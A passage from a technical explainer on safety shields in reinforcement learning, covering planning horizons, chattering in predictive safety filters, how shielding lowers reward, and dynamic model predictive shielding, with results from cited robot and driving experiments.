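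The figure of 25 steps does not carry over to other systems, because a useful avoidance horizon has to cover the time between a mistake and the accident it causes. For a car that has to brake from 20 metres per second, that time is four seconds. Ju and colleagues' list of settings gives $H = 5$, so it is also unclear which horizon they used in their other experiments.

### What each extra step costs in computing time

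For a recovery check with a single backup policy, the work grows in proportion to $N$ because each simulated step needs one prediction. At ten decisions a second, 40 steps require at most 400 predictions a second. A processor that can compute only 100 a second limits $N$ to 10 and the car's speed to 5 metres per second.

An avoidance check that considers every possible future takes far more computation. With two possible actions and two possible responses at each step, there are about a million futures over 10 steps and about a trillion over 20. In *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (2020), Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues proposed doing this computation between decisions. In their version of Snake, the snake can choose a direction only at crossings. While the snake moves along a corridor, the shield models the next few steps, including the opponent's possible moves, and calculates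 the risk of each direction at the next crossing. This technique is called probabilistic model checking.

In their 2022 paper, Könighofer and colleagues measured how long these calculations took at horizons from 10 to 29 steps:

| Horizon | Average time | Longest time |
|---|---|---|
| up to 17 steps | under 1 second | under 1 second |
| 20 steps | under 1 second | about 3 seconds |
| close to 30 steps | over 10 seconds | minutes |

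The longest computation time more than tripled as the horizon grew from 17 to 20 steps. At that rate, a computer ten times as fast would add only about six steps to the horizon. Longer snakes can take up far more positions, but their length made little difference because the shield examines only the positions the snakes can reach within the horizon. By comparison, an earlier shield for a similar game computed everything in advance and needed about six hours for a horizon of 10 steps.

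In this game, a moderate horizon of $H = 15$ was enough to keep the shielded agent from ever losing through a collision during training. Afterwards it won 96 out of 100 games, while an agent trained without a shield won 54. Könighofer and colleagues recommend a horizon longer than the distance between any two neighbouring decision points, so that the check covers at least one further choice.

Shields check only a limited number of steps ahead, because the probability of an eventual violation is often 1 whatever the agent does. In those cases, a shield that checked the entire future against a fixed risk limit would reject every action.

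Their shield can avoid this by comparing each action with the safest one available, but a longer horizon can then make the shield less strict. Suppose the shield allows any action that is at most twice as risky as the safest. If turning left has a 1% risk over the next few steps and turning right has 10%, the shield blocks the right turn. Over a much longer horizon, later dangers might raise the risks to 60% and 64%, and the shield would allow both. A longer avoidance horizon therefore makes a shield stricter when the limit on risk is fixed, but not always when it is relative.

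Running a detailed simulator can also be too slow. Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Model-based Shielding*, describe this problem in bounded prescience shielding, which uses a high-fidelity simulator to check what could happen up to a fixed horizon. They say that in most cases the method is unsuitable for training and works only with short horizons during deployment.

### Chattering near the limit

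Even if a shield looks far enough ahead to keep the system safe, the system may jitter near a limit as control passes back and forth between the controller and the shield. Control engineers call this *chattering*.

Chattering makes the motion jerky and can also undermine the safety guarantee. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2023), in *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters*, point out that engineers may not have measured the model's error under such rapid changes in commands. The real error may then exceed the limit that the shield assumes.

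They reduce chattering by changing what the predictive safety filter minimises. The standard filter plans $N$ steps ahead, but it minimises only the first correction, meaning the difference between the first planned action and the controller's proposal. The multi-step filter adds up the corrections over the next $M$ steps:

$$\sum_{j=0}^{M-1} 0.85^j \, \lVert \hat{a}_j - a_j \rVert^2$$

Here $a_j$ is the planned action at step $j$, and $\hat{a}_j$ is the action the controller would propose. The filter obtains these proposals by simulating the controller for $M$ steps. Later corrections are weighted less, and the tenth has 23% of the weight of the first.

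The longer prediction horizon in the paper's subtitle comes only from increasing $M$. The plan still has to reach the terminal safe set within the same number of steps, 20 in the simulations and 10 on a real drone. The filter therefore finds a safe plan from exactly the same states as before, and the proof of recursive feasibility still holds. A larger $M$ changes only which safe plan the filter chooses. If the simulation shows the controller heading for the limit, the filter can start with small corrections before it needs a large one.

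Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested this on a Crazyflie 2.0, a small quadcopter. The controller's target path swung 1.5 metres to each side, but the drone had to stay within 0.75 metres of the centre and below 0.5 metres per second. Near the boundary, it oscillated by an average of 16.3 centimetres with $M = 1$ and 3.6 centimetres with $M = 10$. The table shows averages over five flights of 497 steps each.

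| Filter | Rate of change of commands | Overall size of corrections | Largest correction | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6 | – | – | – |
| $M = 1$ | 30.3 | 2.96 | 0.46 | 76 |
| $M = 2$ | 23.2 | 2.89 | 0.45 | 81 |
| $M = 5$ | 13.7 | 2.51 | 0.42 | 175 |
| $M = 10$ | 6.2 | 2.03 | 0.30 | 194 |
| $M = 1$ with a penalty on changing commands | 15.9 | 2.67 | 0.44 | 299 |

An intervention here is a step on which the correction is at least 10% as large as the command that the filter sends.

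The last row shows a more obvious remedy for chattering, penalising every change of command. It was less effective than $M = 5$ or $M = 10$ by every measure in the table. It also interfered when there was no danger. In a simulation where a cart followed a rapid but safe path, the penalty pulled the cart well away from the path, while the multi-step filter did not change the commands.

In another simulation, a cart had to move back and forth while keeping its pole within 9.2 degrees of upright. A very accurate model and a 20-step plan did not stop the standard filter from chattering. The multi-step filter reduced the rate of change of commands by up to 73% and the largest correction by up to 52%. Its calculations took 7% longer with $M = 2$, 22% longer with $M = 5$ and 60% longer with $M = 10$.

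This form of the method needs a controller that the filter can simulate, so it doesn't suit a drone with a human pilot. It also intervenes more often. On the Crazyflie, raising $M$ from 1 to 10 increased the number of interventions from 76 to 194, although the overall size of the corrections fell by about 30%. The number of interventions alone can therefore be a misleading measure of how much a shield interferes.

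## Why does enforcing safety lower the reward?

A shield can lower the return in three ways. The safety rule may forbid the most rewarding behaviour, the shield may block more than the rule requires, and training may fail to find the best policy the shield allows. Each loss has a different remedy, so it helps to measure them separately.

### Three losses that add up

Suppose a delivery car earns 100 points minus one for every second of its trip. The fastest route crosses a pedestrian square and takes 20 seconds. The fastest safe route is a narrow lane, which takes 30. The shield's margin for error is too wide for the lane, so the car has to use the ring road, which takes at least 45 seconds. The learned policy brakes more than necessary, so the trip takes 50 seconds.

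Let $J_{\text{all}}$ be the return of the best policy of all, here 80. The best safe policy earns $J_{\text{safe}} = 70$, the best policy the shield allows earns $J_{\text{shield}} = 55$, and the policy that training finds earns $J_{\text{found}} = 50$. Then

$$J_{\text{all}} - J_{\text{found}} = \underbrace{(J_{\text{all}} - J_{\text{safe}})}_{\text{price of the rule}} + \underbrace{(J_{\text{safe}} - J_{\text{shield}})}_{\text{price of conservatism}} + \underbrace{(J_{\text{shield}} - J_{\text{found}})}_{\text{price of learning}}$$

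or 30 = 10 + 15 + 5. All four returns must cover the same episode length, because a loss per step adds up over a longer run.

A safety rule lowers the highest achievable reward only if the most rewarding policy is unsafe. Any method that obeys the rule, with or without a shield, then loses at least the difference in reward between that policy and the best safe one. A conservative shield can lose more reward by also blocking safe policies. This extra loss can't be negative unless the shield is too permissive and allows unsafe policies that earn more than the best safe one.

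Experiments rarely measure $J_{\text{all}}$, the highest reward any policy can achieve. They usually compare a shielded policy with one trained without a shield, which may be far from optimal. The shielded policy can therefore achieve a higher reward than the unshielded one, even though no shield can raise the reward above $J_{\text{all}}$.

### A case with a known optimum

*FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested several shields on a problem simple enough to solve exactly. An object moves along a line, and the policy sets its acceleration, between −1 and 1. The object must stay within 1 unit of the centre, but the reward is highest 2 units away.

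| Controller | Return | Safe runs |
|---|---|---|
| Best safe controller, calculated | −219.37 | 100% |
| Trained with an exact shield | −219.40 | 100% |
| Trained with a crude shield, cautious setting | −241.39 | 99.95% |
| Trained with a crude shield, permissive setting | −187.46 | 0% |
| Trained with a learned shield | −220.64 | 100% |
| The same method, but the policy does not train through the shield | −230.45 | 97.5% |

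The crude shield assumes the object can change speed instantly. With the permissive setting, it lets the object approach the limit too fast to brake in time, so the object enters the forbidden area, where the reward is higher. The best policy without the rule must earn at least as much as this controller, so enforcing the rule lowers the best achievable reward by at least 32 points.

With the cautious setting, the return with the crude shield was 22 points lower than with the best safe controller. Almost all of this gap probably comes from the shield's conservatism, since the same learning algorithm came within 0.03 points of the optimum with the exact shield. In the last row, the policy never learned to account for the shield's corrections, and the return was about 10 points lower than with normal training. Most of that drop comes from this failure to learn, although the shield itself was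 also slightly worse in that version.

A designer can make the shield less conservative. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, trains the shield by reinforcement learning and penalises large corrections, so that the shield restricts the policy as little as possible.

### Adding a shield after training

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes a common view that hard safety constraints disrupt learning and limit the performance a policy can eventually reach. Much of the evidence for this view comes from policies trained without the shield that was later applied to them.

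In *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024), a simulated quadcopter had to follow a figure of eight that extended slightly beyond the permitted area. The highest possible return was 250. A policy trained without a predictive safety filter earned 222.1 on its own and 200.2 when the filter was added. Training with the filter, safe starting states and a penalty on corrections raised the return to 214.1, recovering about 60% of the loss. However, the results varied by about 14 to 17 points, and a policy trained without the filter but with a small penalty for violations earned almost as much, 210.3. The benefit was larger on a real drone, where the return rose from 263.5 to 316.1.

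The policy also came to depend on the shield. Without it, the return of the policy that had earned 214.1 fell to 31.2.

*Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in a game between two four-legged robots. Each robot tries to reach the other's end of the field, and loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. Adding a shield to policies trained without one made them safer, but changed their win rates by at most 7.4 percentage points. The best of these policies won 56% of its games without a shield, and the best with a shield won 53.5%, while policies trained with the shield won 76.5%. In a version with an attacker and a defender, adding a shield lowered one policy's win rate from 68% to 46% without making it safer. Wu and colleagues explain that policies trained without a shield keep proposing unsafe actions, so the shield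 intervenes often.

Interventions also take a robot into situations that it did not see in training. If the robot learns from demonstrations, the designer usually can't collect demonstrations of exactly these situations, because they depend on the policy, the shield and the surroundings together. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) instead proposes demonstrating a wider variety of ways to complete the task.

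There is a formal limit on the loss from adding a shield to a finished policy, but it is very loose. *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (2026) proves that the return falls by at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{2}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\delta}$$

where $\delta$ limits how much the shield changes the probabilities of actions, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and $\epsilon$ is the most that any single action can raise or lower the expected return. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the limit is 140 points. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the whole return can't exceed 100. The bound also requires $\delta$ to be finite. If actions are continuous and the shield moves many different proposals to exactly the same action, the divergence is infinite.

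### When the nearest safe action is a poor one

Many shields replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (Gros, Zanon and Bemporad, 2020) shows that the nearest safe action is not always the best safe action.

Suppose a car would ideally take a bend with throttle 1 and steering 1, but it skids if the two add up to more than 1. Each missing unit of steering matters more than a missing unit of throttle, and the return lost is

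$$(1 - \text{throttle})^2 + 9\,(1 - \text{steering})^2$$

The nearest safe action sets throttle and steering both to 0.5 and loses 2.5 points. The best safe action sets throttle to 0.1 and steering to 0.9, and loses 0.9 points.

Gros and colleagues suggest that in Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the value of every action, the controller should choose the safe action with the highest estimated value instead of choosing the best action overall and then correcting it. *Curvature-Guided Safety Filters* (2026) keeps the correction but measures distance differently, giving more weight to changes that affect the value more. In the example, this would lead to the best safe action. Banerjee and colleagues call the value lost through a poor replacement "recovery regret", and they try to reduce it by planning, in a method called dynamic model predictive shielding.

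### How corrections can bias the policy update

A policy can learn to avoid poor replacements by proposing good safe actions itself. However, the corrections can interfere with this learning.

Many algorithms train two networks. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates how good its actions are. If the actor outputs a single action $a = \pi_\theta(s)$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, the update follows

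$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(s)\, \nabla_a A(s, a)\right]$$

The advantage $A(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$, minus the expected return when the policy chooses the action in that state. The formula combines how the parameters affect the action with how the action affects the return.

With a shield, the parameters determine the proposal, but the return depends on the executed action. If the critic evaluates executed actions, Gros and colleagues show that the update needs an extra matrix $M$:

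$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(s)\, M(s)\, \nabla_a A(s, a)\right]$$

The matrix describes how the executed action changes when the proposal changes. Without it, the update is generally biased.

In the bend, the shield reduces the proposal (1, 1) to (0.5, 0.5). At that point, the critic's gradient is (1, 9), so the uncorrected update increases both throttle and steering, but the shield blocks increasing both at once. The corrected gradient is (−4, 4), which reduces throttle and increases steering, moving towards the best safe action.

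The mistake does no harm in this state, because the shield removes the excess and the executed action still moves in the right direction. But a neural network uses the same parameters in every state, so the push towards more throttle can also change the car's behaviour on other roads, where the shield does not correct it.

Policies that choose actions at random need a different correction, in which the update must use the probability of the proposed action together with the advantage of the executed one. For algorithms that learn only from the current policy's data, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues similarly recommend recording the proposed action along with the reward and next state that the executed action produced.

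Gros and colleagues show that some common ways of combining a shield with learning are flawed, and they provide corrections. They did not measure how much these errors reduce return, but they expect the loss from ignoring the corrections to depend on the problem.

### When different proposals have the same result

Even an unbiased update may contain too little information. If the shield reduces a throttle of 2 or 3 to 1, both proposals earn the same reward, so the policy gets no indication that it should propose less, even if the best throttle is 0.5. Markgraf, Sawant, Gros and colleagues (2025) call this "action aliasing" in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*.

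One way to train with a shield is to treat it as part of the environment, so the critic learns the value of each proposed action, including the effect of any correction. Another is to treat it as part of the policy and calculate the update through the correction, as the matrix $M$ does. The best achievable return is the same either way, but aliasing affects the two methods differently. When the shield is part of the policy, the calculation removes every change that the shield would cancel. When it is part of the environment, a perfect critic would have the same problem, but an imperfect one may still provide useful guidance.

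The tests covered a pendulum, a quadcopter, a navigation task and an energy management system. With policies that output a single action, several training runs failed to converge when the shield was part of the policy, but none failed when it was part of the environment. Penalising the distance between the proposed and executed actions largely solved the problem. With this penalty, putting the shield in the policy worked as well as or better than putting it in the environment, but took 3 to 12 times as long to compute. In some tests, too large a penalty reduced the return.

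### When the shield blocks exploration

A shield may also keep the agent from finding a good route. Suppose a shield learns from experience which roads are safe, and blocks a bridge because it has no data about that bridge. The car then never crosses the bridge, so the shield never gets the data. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a trade-off between safety and exploration for shields that learn while the policy is training.

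A shield that never updates its model can't correct such a mistake. *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (2020) acknowledges its fixed worst-case model as a limitation and suggests that more expressive shields could improve the learner's performance. If the bridge is in fact safe, a conservative shield will still keep the agent off it, however long the agent trains.

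Blocking dangerous actions can also make exploration more efficient. In Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues' simulation, policies trained with the filter and safe starting states reached 80% of their final return ten times faster than policies trained the standard way. Pranger and Könighofer trained agents in a grid world with lava, where agents can slip. The shielded agents earned high rewards early, while the unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava.

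### What a perfect shield would cost

Oh and colleagues prove that a policy trained with a perfect shield can eventually do as well as the best safe policy. Let $V$ again be the set of states from which some controller can keep the system safe forever. An action is safe if every state it could lead to lies in $V$. A *perfect shield* $\phi$ replaces every unsafe action with a safe one and leaves every safe action unchanged:

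$$\phi(s,a) \in A_{\text{safe}}(s) \ \text{ for every } a, \qquad \phi(s,a) = a \ \text{ if } a \in A_{\text{safe}}(s)$$

In a *filtered decision process*, the shield is part of the environment. The policy may propose any action $a$ in a state $s$, but the next state and the reward depend on $\phi(s,a)$, the action the shield returns. To a policy learning to drive, the shield is like a throttle that is physically unable to cause a crash.

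The theorem has three parts:

1. If every episode starts in $V$, the system stays safe throughout training, whatever the policy proposes.
2. A learning algorithm that converges on ordinary decision processes with discounting and bounded rewards also converges on the filtered one, provided that its usual requirements still hold, such as sufficient exploration.
3. If a policy's return is within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum in the filtered process, then the policy and shield together are safe and come within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe policy.

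The proof of the third part compares the choices available in each state. The shield turns every proposal into a safe action, and the policy can obtain any safe action by proposing it. If $W(s')$ is the value of the next state, then

$$\max_{a \in A} \left\{ r(s,\phi(s,a)) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[W(s')] \right\} = \max_{b \in A_{\text{safe}}(s)} \left\{ r(s,b) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[W(s')] \right\}$$

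where the next state follows the executed action on both sides. The left side describes the best choice in the filtered process, and the right side the best choice for a policy restricted to safe actions. The optimal values of all states must satisfy this equation, and with a discount factor below 1 it has only one solution. The optimal values are therefore the same. Running the trained policy through the same shield also produces exactly the behaviour it had in the filtered process, so it keeps its return.

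The proof doesn't depend on which safe action the shield substitutes. In the bend, a shield could replace every unsafe proposal with full braking without changing the optimum, because the best policy itself proposes throttle 0.1 and steering 0.9. A poor replacement lowers the return only while the policy still proposes unsafe actions.

By definition, a perfect shield loses no reward to conservatism. The loss from learning disappears only in the limit, as training approaches the optimum, and the theorem doesn't establish how long that takes. The loss from the rule itself remains, so the car in the delivery example could eventually earn 70 points but never 80.

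*Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) had earlier proved a similar theorem, that if an algorithm would find an optimal policy without the shield, it finds the best safe policy with it. Oh and colleagues argue that earlier results of this type do not describe the largest possible safe set, so they cannot rule out that conservatism lowers the reward. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove a comparable result for shields that allow a small risk. Wu and colleagues extend the theorem to two-player games in which both players use perfect shields.

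### How far the tests support the theorem

Oh and colleagues tested their approach on the Car robot in Safety Gymnasium, a suite of simulated robot tasks. The car has two driven wheels and one that rolls freely. In the Goal task, it has to reach a fixed point without hitting any of four pillars or crossing a wall. In the Circle task, it earns reward for driving quickly along a circle inside a square wall.

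Each method was trained five times, for 100,000 steps on the Goal task and 150,000 on the Circle task. One shield simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of a learned backup policy, and accepted the action if the simulated car stopped safely. The other used a neural network to estimate whether the car could stay safe. Two methods without a shield were included for comparison: soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard learning algorithm, and constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which limits the expected cost of violations.

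| | Simulation-based shield | Network-based shield | SAC | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations in training | none | some | more | more |
| Return on Goal | about equal to SAC | about equal to SAC | high | much lower |
| Return on Circle | highest | about equal to SAC | medium | very low |

With much longer training, CPO reached about the same return as the others on Goal and as SAC on Circle.

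These results show that a shield need not reduce the return and can speed up learning. On Circle, policies with the simulation-based shield learned much faster than the others. But the backup policy had to be trained separately for 2 million steps, 20 times as many as the task policy needed on Goal. Designers can reuse the shield, without repeating this training, for every task with the same robot and hazards.

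The tests are weaker evidence that the policies reached the best safe return, because Oh and colleagues did not know what that return was. SAC's return is not a reliable substitute. On Circle, the simulation-based shield led to a higher return than SAC, so SAC had not found the best policy. SAC also learned to be careful because its episodes ended at the first violation, so comparing it with the shielded policies doesn't show how much reward is lost by enforcing the rule. The two shields led to different returns on Circle, although the theorem implies the same optimum for all perfect shields. Either at least one shield was imperfect or training had not reached the optimum.

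Both shields were approximations. The simulation-based one checks for recovery using a single backup policy, so it can block safe actions. For this car, that probably reduces the reward only slightly, because a stationary car is always safe and stopping is easy. A hopping robot is much harder to protect, and the shield with a Gaussian process model prevented one from ever hopping forward.

Zhang and colleagues' experiment with a moving object is a more direct test because the optimum is known. Training with an exact shield came within 0.03 points of that optimum, as the theorem predicts. They also tested a learned shield on a simulated humanoid that had to walk without entering areas reserved for people. With this shield, the robot kept 97% of the return of an unshielded policy, and the share of safe runs rose from 80% to 99.95%. When the robot was pushed hard at the start, it kept only 65%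 of the return, and 85% of runs were safe. A simpler shield was almost as safe in that test and kept 94%. Some of the loss therefore came from the learned shield's method, which makes the robot fall away from people when it can't keep its balance safely.

### Where the two sides disagree

Gros and colleagues agree with Oh and colleagues that a good enough shield does not rule out the best safe policy, and both groups recommend taking the shield into account during training. Gros and colleagues object to learning methods that ignore the shield's corrections. Oh and colleagues avoid that problem by making the shield part of the environment.

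The disagreement is about how far these results apply to imperfect shields and limited training. Oh and colleagues conclude that the conflict between safety and performance is not inherent, and recommend the most permissive shield available. Their theorem supports this for losses from conservatism and learning, but not for the reward lost to the safety rule itself. It also doesn't establish how much an almost perfect shield would reduce return. A small error can greatly reduce return if it closes the only good route. For example, the delivery car loses 15 points if the shield's margin is even a centimetre too wide for the lane.

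## Can better recovery plans win the reward back?

Better recovery plans can restore some of the reward lost by using a shield, but not the part lost because the shield rejects safe actions. They help mainly because the learned policy trains better with them.

Suppose a lorry is parked on a wide, empty road, and the learned policy proposes driving straight on. Under standard model predictive shielding, the backup policy, which does not account for the task, brakes the car. If the learned policy never proposes anything else, the car ends up stopped behind the lorry, although it could easily have steered around it. *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (2026) points out that because the learned policy does not account for safety, the backup policy may have to step in often, which leads to poor performance.

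### Recovery regret

Banerjee and colleagues measure this loss as *recovery regret*, the expected value lost by taking the shield's replacement action instead of the best one:

$$RR = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \rho}\left[\, I(s)\left(V^*(s) - Q^*(s, \pi_b(s))\right)\right]$$

Here $I(s)$ is 1 if the shield intervenes in state $s$ and 0 otherwise. $V^*(s)$ is the best expected return from $s$, and $Q^*(s, \pi_b(s))$ is the expected return from taking the backup policy's action once and acting optimally afterward. The average is over the states the shielded system visits, with later visits discounted.

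Small regrets at each intervention can add up to a large loss. Suppose the trip is still worth 50 points to the car behind the lorry, and standing still earns nothing. With a discount factor of 0.99, waiting for one step reduces the 50 points to 49.5, so the regret is 0.5. The car loses another 0.5 at every further step it waits. A standard result in reinforcement learning is that dividing the average regret by $1 - \gamma$ gives the total discounted return lost at interventions. If the car stands there for the whole episode, it loses $0.5 / 0.01 = 50$ points, the full value of the trip.

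Recovery regret leaves out any reward the learned policy loses through its own choices. It may also include some of the reward lost by following the safety rule, because $V^*$ is the best return of any policy, safe or not.

### Planning a way around

Banerjee and colleagues' remedy, dynamic model predictive shielding, keeps the recovery check and changes what happens when an action fails it:

1. The shield runs the usual recovery check on the learned policy's action. If the action passes, the car carries it out.
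2. Otherwise, a planner searches for the most rewarding sequence of actions over the next $n$ steps. Every state along the way must be recoverable.
3. The car carries out the first action of this plan. At the next step, the whole procedure starts again with a new proposal from the learned policy.
4. If the planner finds no plan, the old backup policy acts.

The planner gives each plan the score

$$J = \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} \gamma^i r_i + \gamma^n Q(s_n, a_n)$$

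The sum is the reward during the plan, and the last term is the learned policy's estimate of the reward after the plan ends. In an example from the paper, a robot can pass an obstacle on either side, and both routes earn about the same reward over the next $n$ steps. A puddle lies on the right, beyond the end of the plan, and driving through it would reduce the reward. The planner chooses the left side because the puddle lowers the value estimate for the right.

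The search is a Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play Go. It starts from the current state, samples ten random actions and discards those that lead to unrecoverable states. It then repeatedly follows a promising path through the tree, adds ten more actions at the end, and uses the result to update the estimates along the path. Rarely tried paths get a bonus so that the search doesn't settle on one too early. After 100 expansions, it has examined about 1,000 states, compared with 111,110 in a complete tree with ten actions per state and five steps.

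A bad plan from this search lowers the reward but doesn't affect safety. The planner's action and the backup policy's action both lead to recoverable states, so the induction proof for standard shielding still works.

The learned policy also trains on the plans. Each shield intervention adds two records to the training data. One links the rejected action to a large penalty, and the other links the planned action to the reward it earned, so the policy learns what to do in that situation as well as what to avoid. Under standard shielding, its only example of a safe action would be braking.

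### Why five steps change the bound so little

Banerjee and colleagues prove that recovery regret is at most of order $\gamma^n$ if the planner has unlimited time to search. Let $B$ be the largest error in the learned value estimate at any state $n$ steps ahead. Only the last term of the score is an estimate, so the score of a plan differs from its true value by at most $B\gamma^n$. The chosen plan may look better than it is by this amount, and the best plan may look worse by the same amount. If the search also misses the highest score by up to $\epsilon_m$ after $m$ samples, then for the chosen plan's first action $a_0$

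$$V^*(s) - Q^*(s, a_0) \le 2B\gamma^n + \epsilon_m$$

This holds at every intervention, so it also holds for the average. As the number of samples grows, $\epsilon_m$ tends to zero. $B$ is finite if, for example, rewards are bounded, the sets of states and actions are closed and bounded, and the estimate is continuous. For some unbounded problems, the paper proves a slightly weaker bound of order $n\gamma^n$.

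The regret bound shrinks exponentially with planning depth, but slowly. With $\gamma = 0.99$, planning five steps ahead multiplies the bound by 0.951, a reduction of only 5%. Halving it takes 69 steps, which no tree search of this kind could manage. Reducing the learned value function's error $B$ from 10 points to 1 cuts the bound by 90%, so the guarantee depends mainly on how accurate that function is. Early in training, when the function is still poor, the bound may exceed the largest possible loss. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no action can lose more than 100 points, but with an error of 100 the bound for five steps is 190.

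The proof also assumes that the planner is allowed to choose the best plan. Suppose the car is travelling at 10 metres per second and needs 10 metres to stop. The fastest safe route holds this speed until 7 metres before the lorry and then swerves. The planner rejects this route because braking alone couldn't prevent a crash once the car is within 10 metres of the lorry and still heading for it. The car has to swerve earlier or slow down, which reduces its return. Planning further ahead doesn't remove this loss, although the theorem implies that it should vanish. The theorem is correct if $V^*$ is the best return among plans that pass the recovery check.

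For the same reason, a planner can't make the shield less conservative. The standard and dynamic shields accept the same proposals, and the learned policy can propose any action the planner might choose, so the best possible return is the same under both shields. If the shield's margin closes the narrow lane to the delivery car, the car still loses those 15 points. The planner can help only with the 5 points the car loses because training has not found the best route the shield allows.

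In principle, training could recover those points without a planner. Oh and colleagues proved that with a perfect shield, the choice of replacement action doesn't affect the best policy training can eventually reach. But their result assumes the agent explores enough, and a backup policy that always retreats may prevent that exploration.

### Thirteen tasks

Banerjee and colleagues tested their method on 13 simulated tasks, with five training runs each. Five tasks have no moving obstacles, such as driving up a hill or getting past a fixed obstacle. The other eight combine four layouts with two robots. In one layout, obstacles move in circles on the robot's path. In the other three, the goal lies behind one rotating wall with a gap, two such walls, or two thick ones. One robot can accelerate in any direction, and the other has two independently driven wheels. The planner looked $n = 5$ steps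 ahead, and episodes with moving obstacles lasted at most 500 steps.

| Task | Robot | Interventions, standard | Interventions, dynamic | Return, standard | Return, dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circling obstacles | free | 144.1 | 9.3 | −1.3 | 13.2 |
| One wall | free | 0.2 | 0.1 | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| Two walls | free | 28.3 | 4.5 | 11.5 | 12.7 |
| Two thick walls | free | 239.8 | 24.2 | −0.9 | 13.0 |
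| Circling obstacles | wheeled | 144.9 | 105.2 | 6.3 | 7.4 |
| One wall | wheeled | 7.4 | 3.1 | 11.4 | 11.5 |
| Two walls | wheeled | 52.5 | 5.5 | 10.9 | 13.1 |
| Two thick walls | wheeled | 106.2 | 18.4 | 8.5 | 13.0 |
| Average | | 90.4 | 21.3 | 7.3 | 11.9 |

After training, the dynamic shield intervened 76% less often per episode on average, matching the paper's headline figure. The paper's text gives averages of 24.7 and 124.1 interventions, which don't match its table. The headline figure of 29% higher returns doesn't follow from simple averages, which give increases of 65% for the eight tasks above, 30% for the five static ones and 41% for all 13. Such percentages mean little when some returns are negative, so the individual tasks are more informative. Two of the eight tasks account for three quarters of the gain in return. Planning made almost no difference with one rotating wall, and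 the wheeled robot among circling obstacles still needed more than 100 interventions per episode.

The backup policy's interference is clearest with the thick walls. When the free-moving robot tried to enter the first gap, the standard shield pushed it back out, and in most runs it still didn't get past the first wall by the end of training. The standard shield often intervened more as training went on, because the policy explored less, headed straight for the goal and was repeatedly blocked. With the dynamic shield, the robot got through the gaps early on but then often wandered, because its value estimates were still poor. As the estimates improved, the plans improved too, and the shield intervened less often.

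Each policy was tested with the shield it had trained with, so the results don't separate the benefit of better actions during an intervention from the benefit of learning from them. But two of the static tasks suggest that learning matters a great deal. On *obstacle*, where the obstacle is beside the direct route, the return was 8.6 with the standard shield and 32.7 with the dynamic one. On *obstacle2*, where the obstacle blocks the route, the returns were −1.8 and 20.2. Neither shield intervened in the final tests on these tasks, so recovery regret was zero and the standard shield's poor results came entirely from what the policies had learned. The average of 8.6 probably reflects one very bad run out of five, because the standard deviation was 47.9 and no method earned more than about 33.

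Planning brought no benefit on the other three static tasks. The two shields earned the same reward on both road tasks, and the standard shield did slightly better on the hill task, with 85.1 against 81.2.

Banerjee and colleagues also compared their method with four others. They ran REVEL, the 2020 method with a fixed worst-case model, only on the five static tasks, because such a model is hard to write for moving obstacles. It earned less than the dynamic shield on all five. The other three methods, CPO, PPO-Lagrangian and TD3, have no shield. PPO-Lagrangian adjusts the weight of a safety penalty during training, while TD3 was given a fixed penalty for unsafe steps. All three had negative returns on every task with moving obstacles. According to the paper, the penalties taught them to stay away from the goal as well as the obstacles. But they had only 200,000 training steps and no exact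 model to plan with. In Oh and colleagues' tests, CPO caught up on one task after much longer training.

The methods without a shield did better on *obstacle2*:

| Method | Return | Violations per episode |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 34.1 | 6.4 |
| CPO | 33.0 | 0.9 |
| Dynamic shield | 20.2 | 0 |
| REVEL | 9.3 | 0 |
| TD3 | −1.2 | 0 |
| Standard shield | −1.8 | 0 |

Following the safety rule may account for part of the gap of about 13 points. But CPO broke the rule only about once per episode, and a slightly wider path around the obstacle would probably reduce the return only a little. The dynamic shield's return also varied widely between runs (standard deviation 15.2), so some runs probably never learned a good way around the obstacle.

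A later comparison, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, includes both shields. Many of its figures for them match the original ones almost exactly, so they are not independent confirmation. Five of its tasks are new for the two shields. On two of them, balancing the cart and pole and the hopping robot, both shields earned the same return. They differed on the other three:

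| Task | Standard shield | Dynamic shield |
|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole at a target speed | 43.2 ± 11.1 | 65.1 ± 23.1 |
| *obstacle3* | −0.7 ± 2.1 | 4.3 ± 5.9 |
| *obstacle4* | −1.1 ± 3.1 | 11.3 ± 8.0 |

The dynamic shield did better on all three, but the standard errors are large and there were only five runs, so none of the differences is clear on its own.

### One, five or nine steps

Banerjee and colleagues trained the free-moving robot behind two thick walls with planning horizons of $n = 1$, 5 and 9 steps. One step did not work, but five led to far higher returns and far fewer interventions. Nine steps produced good results sooner than five, though both eventually reached the same level.

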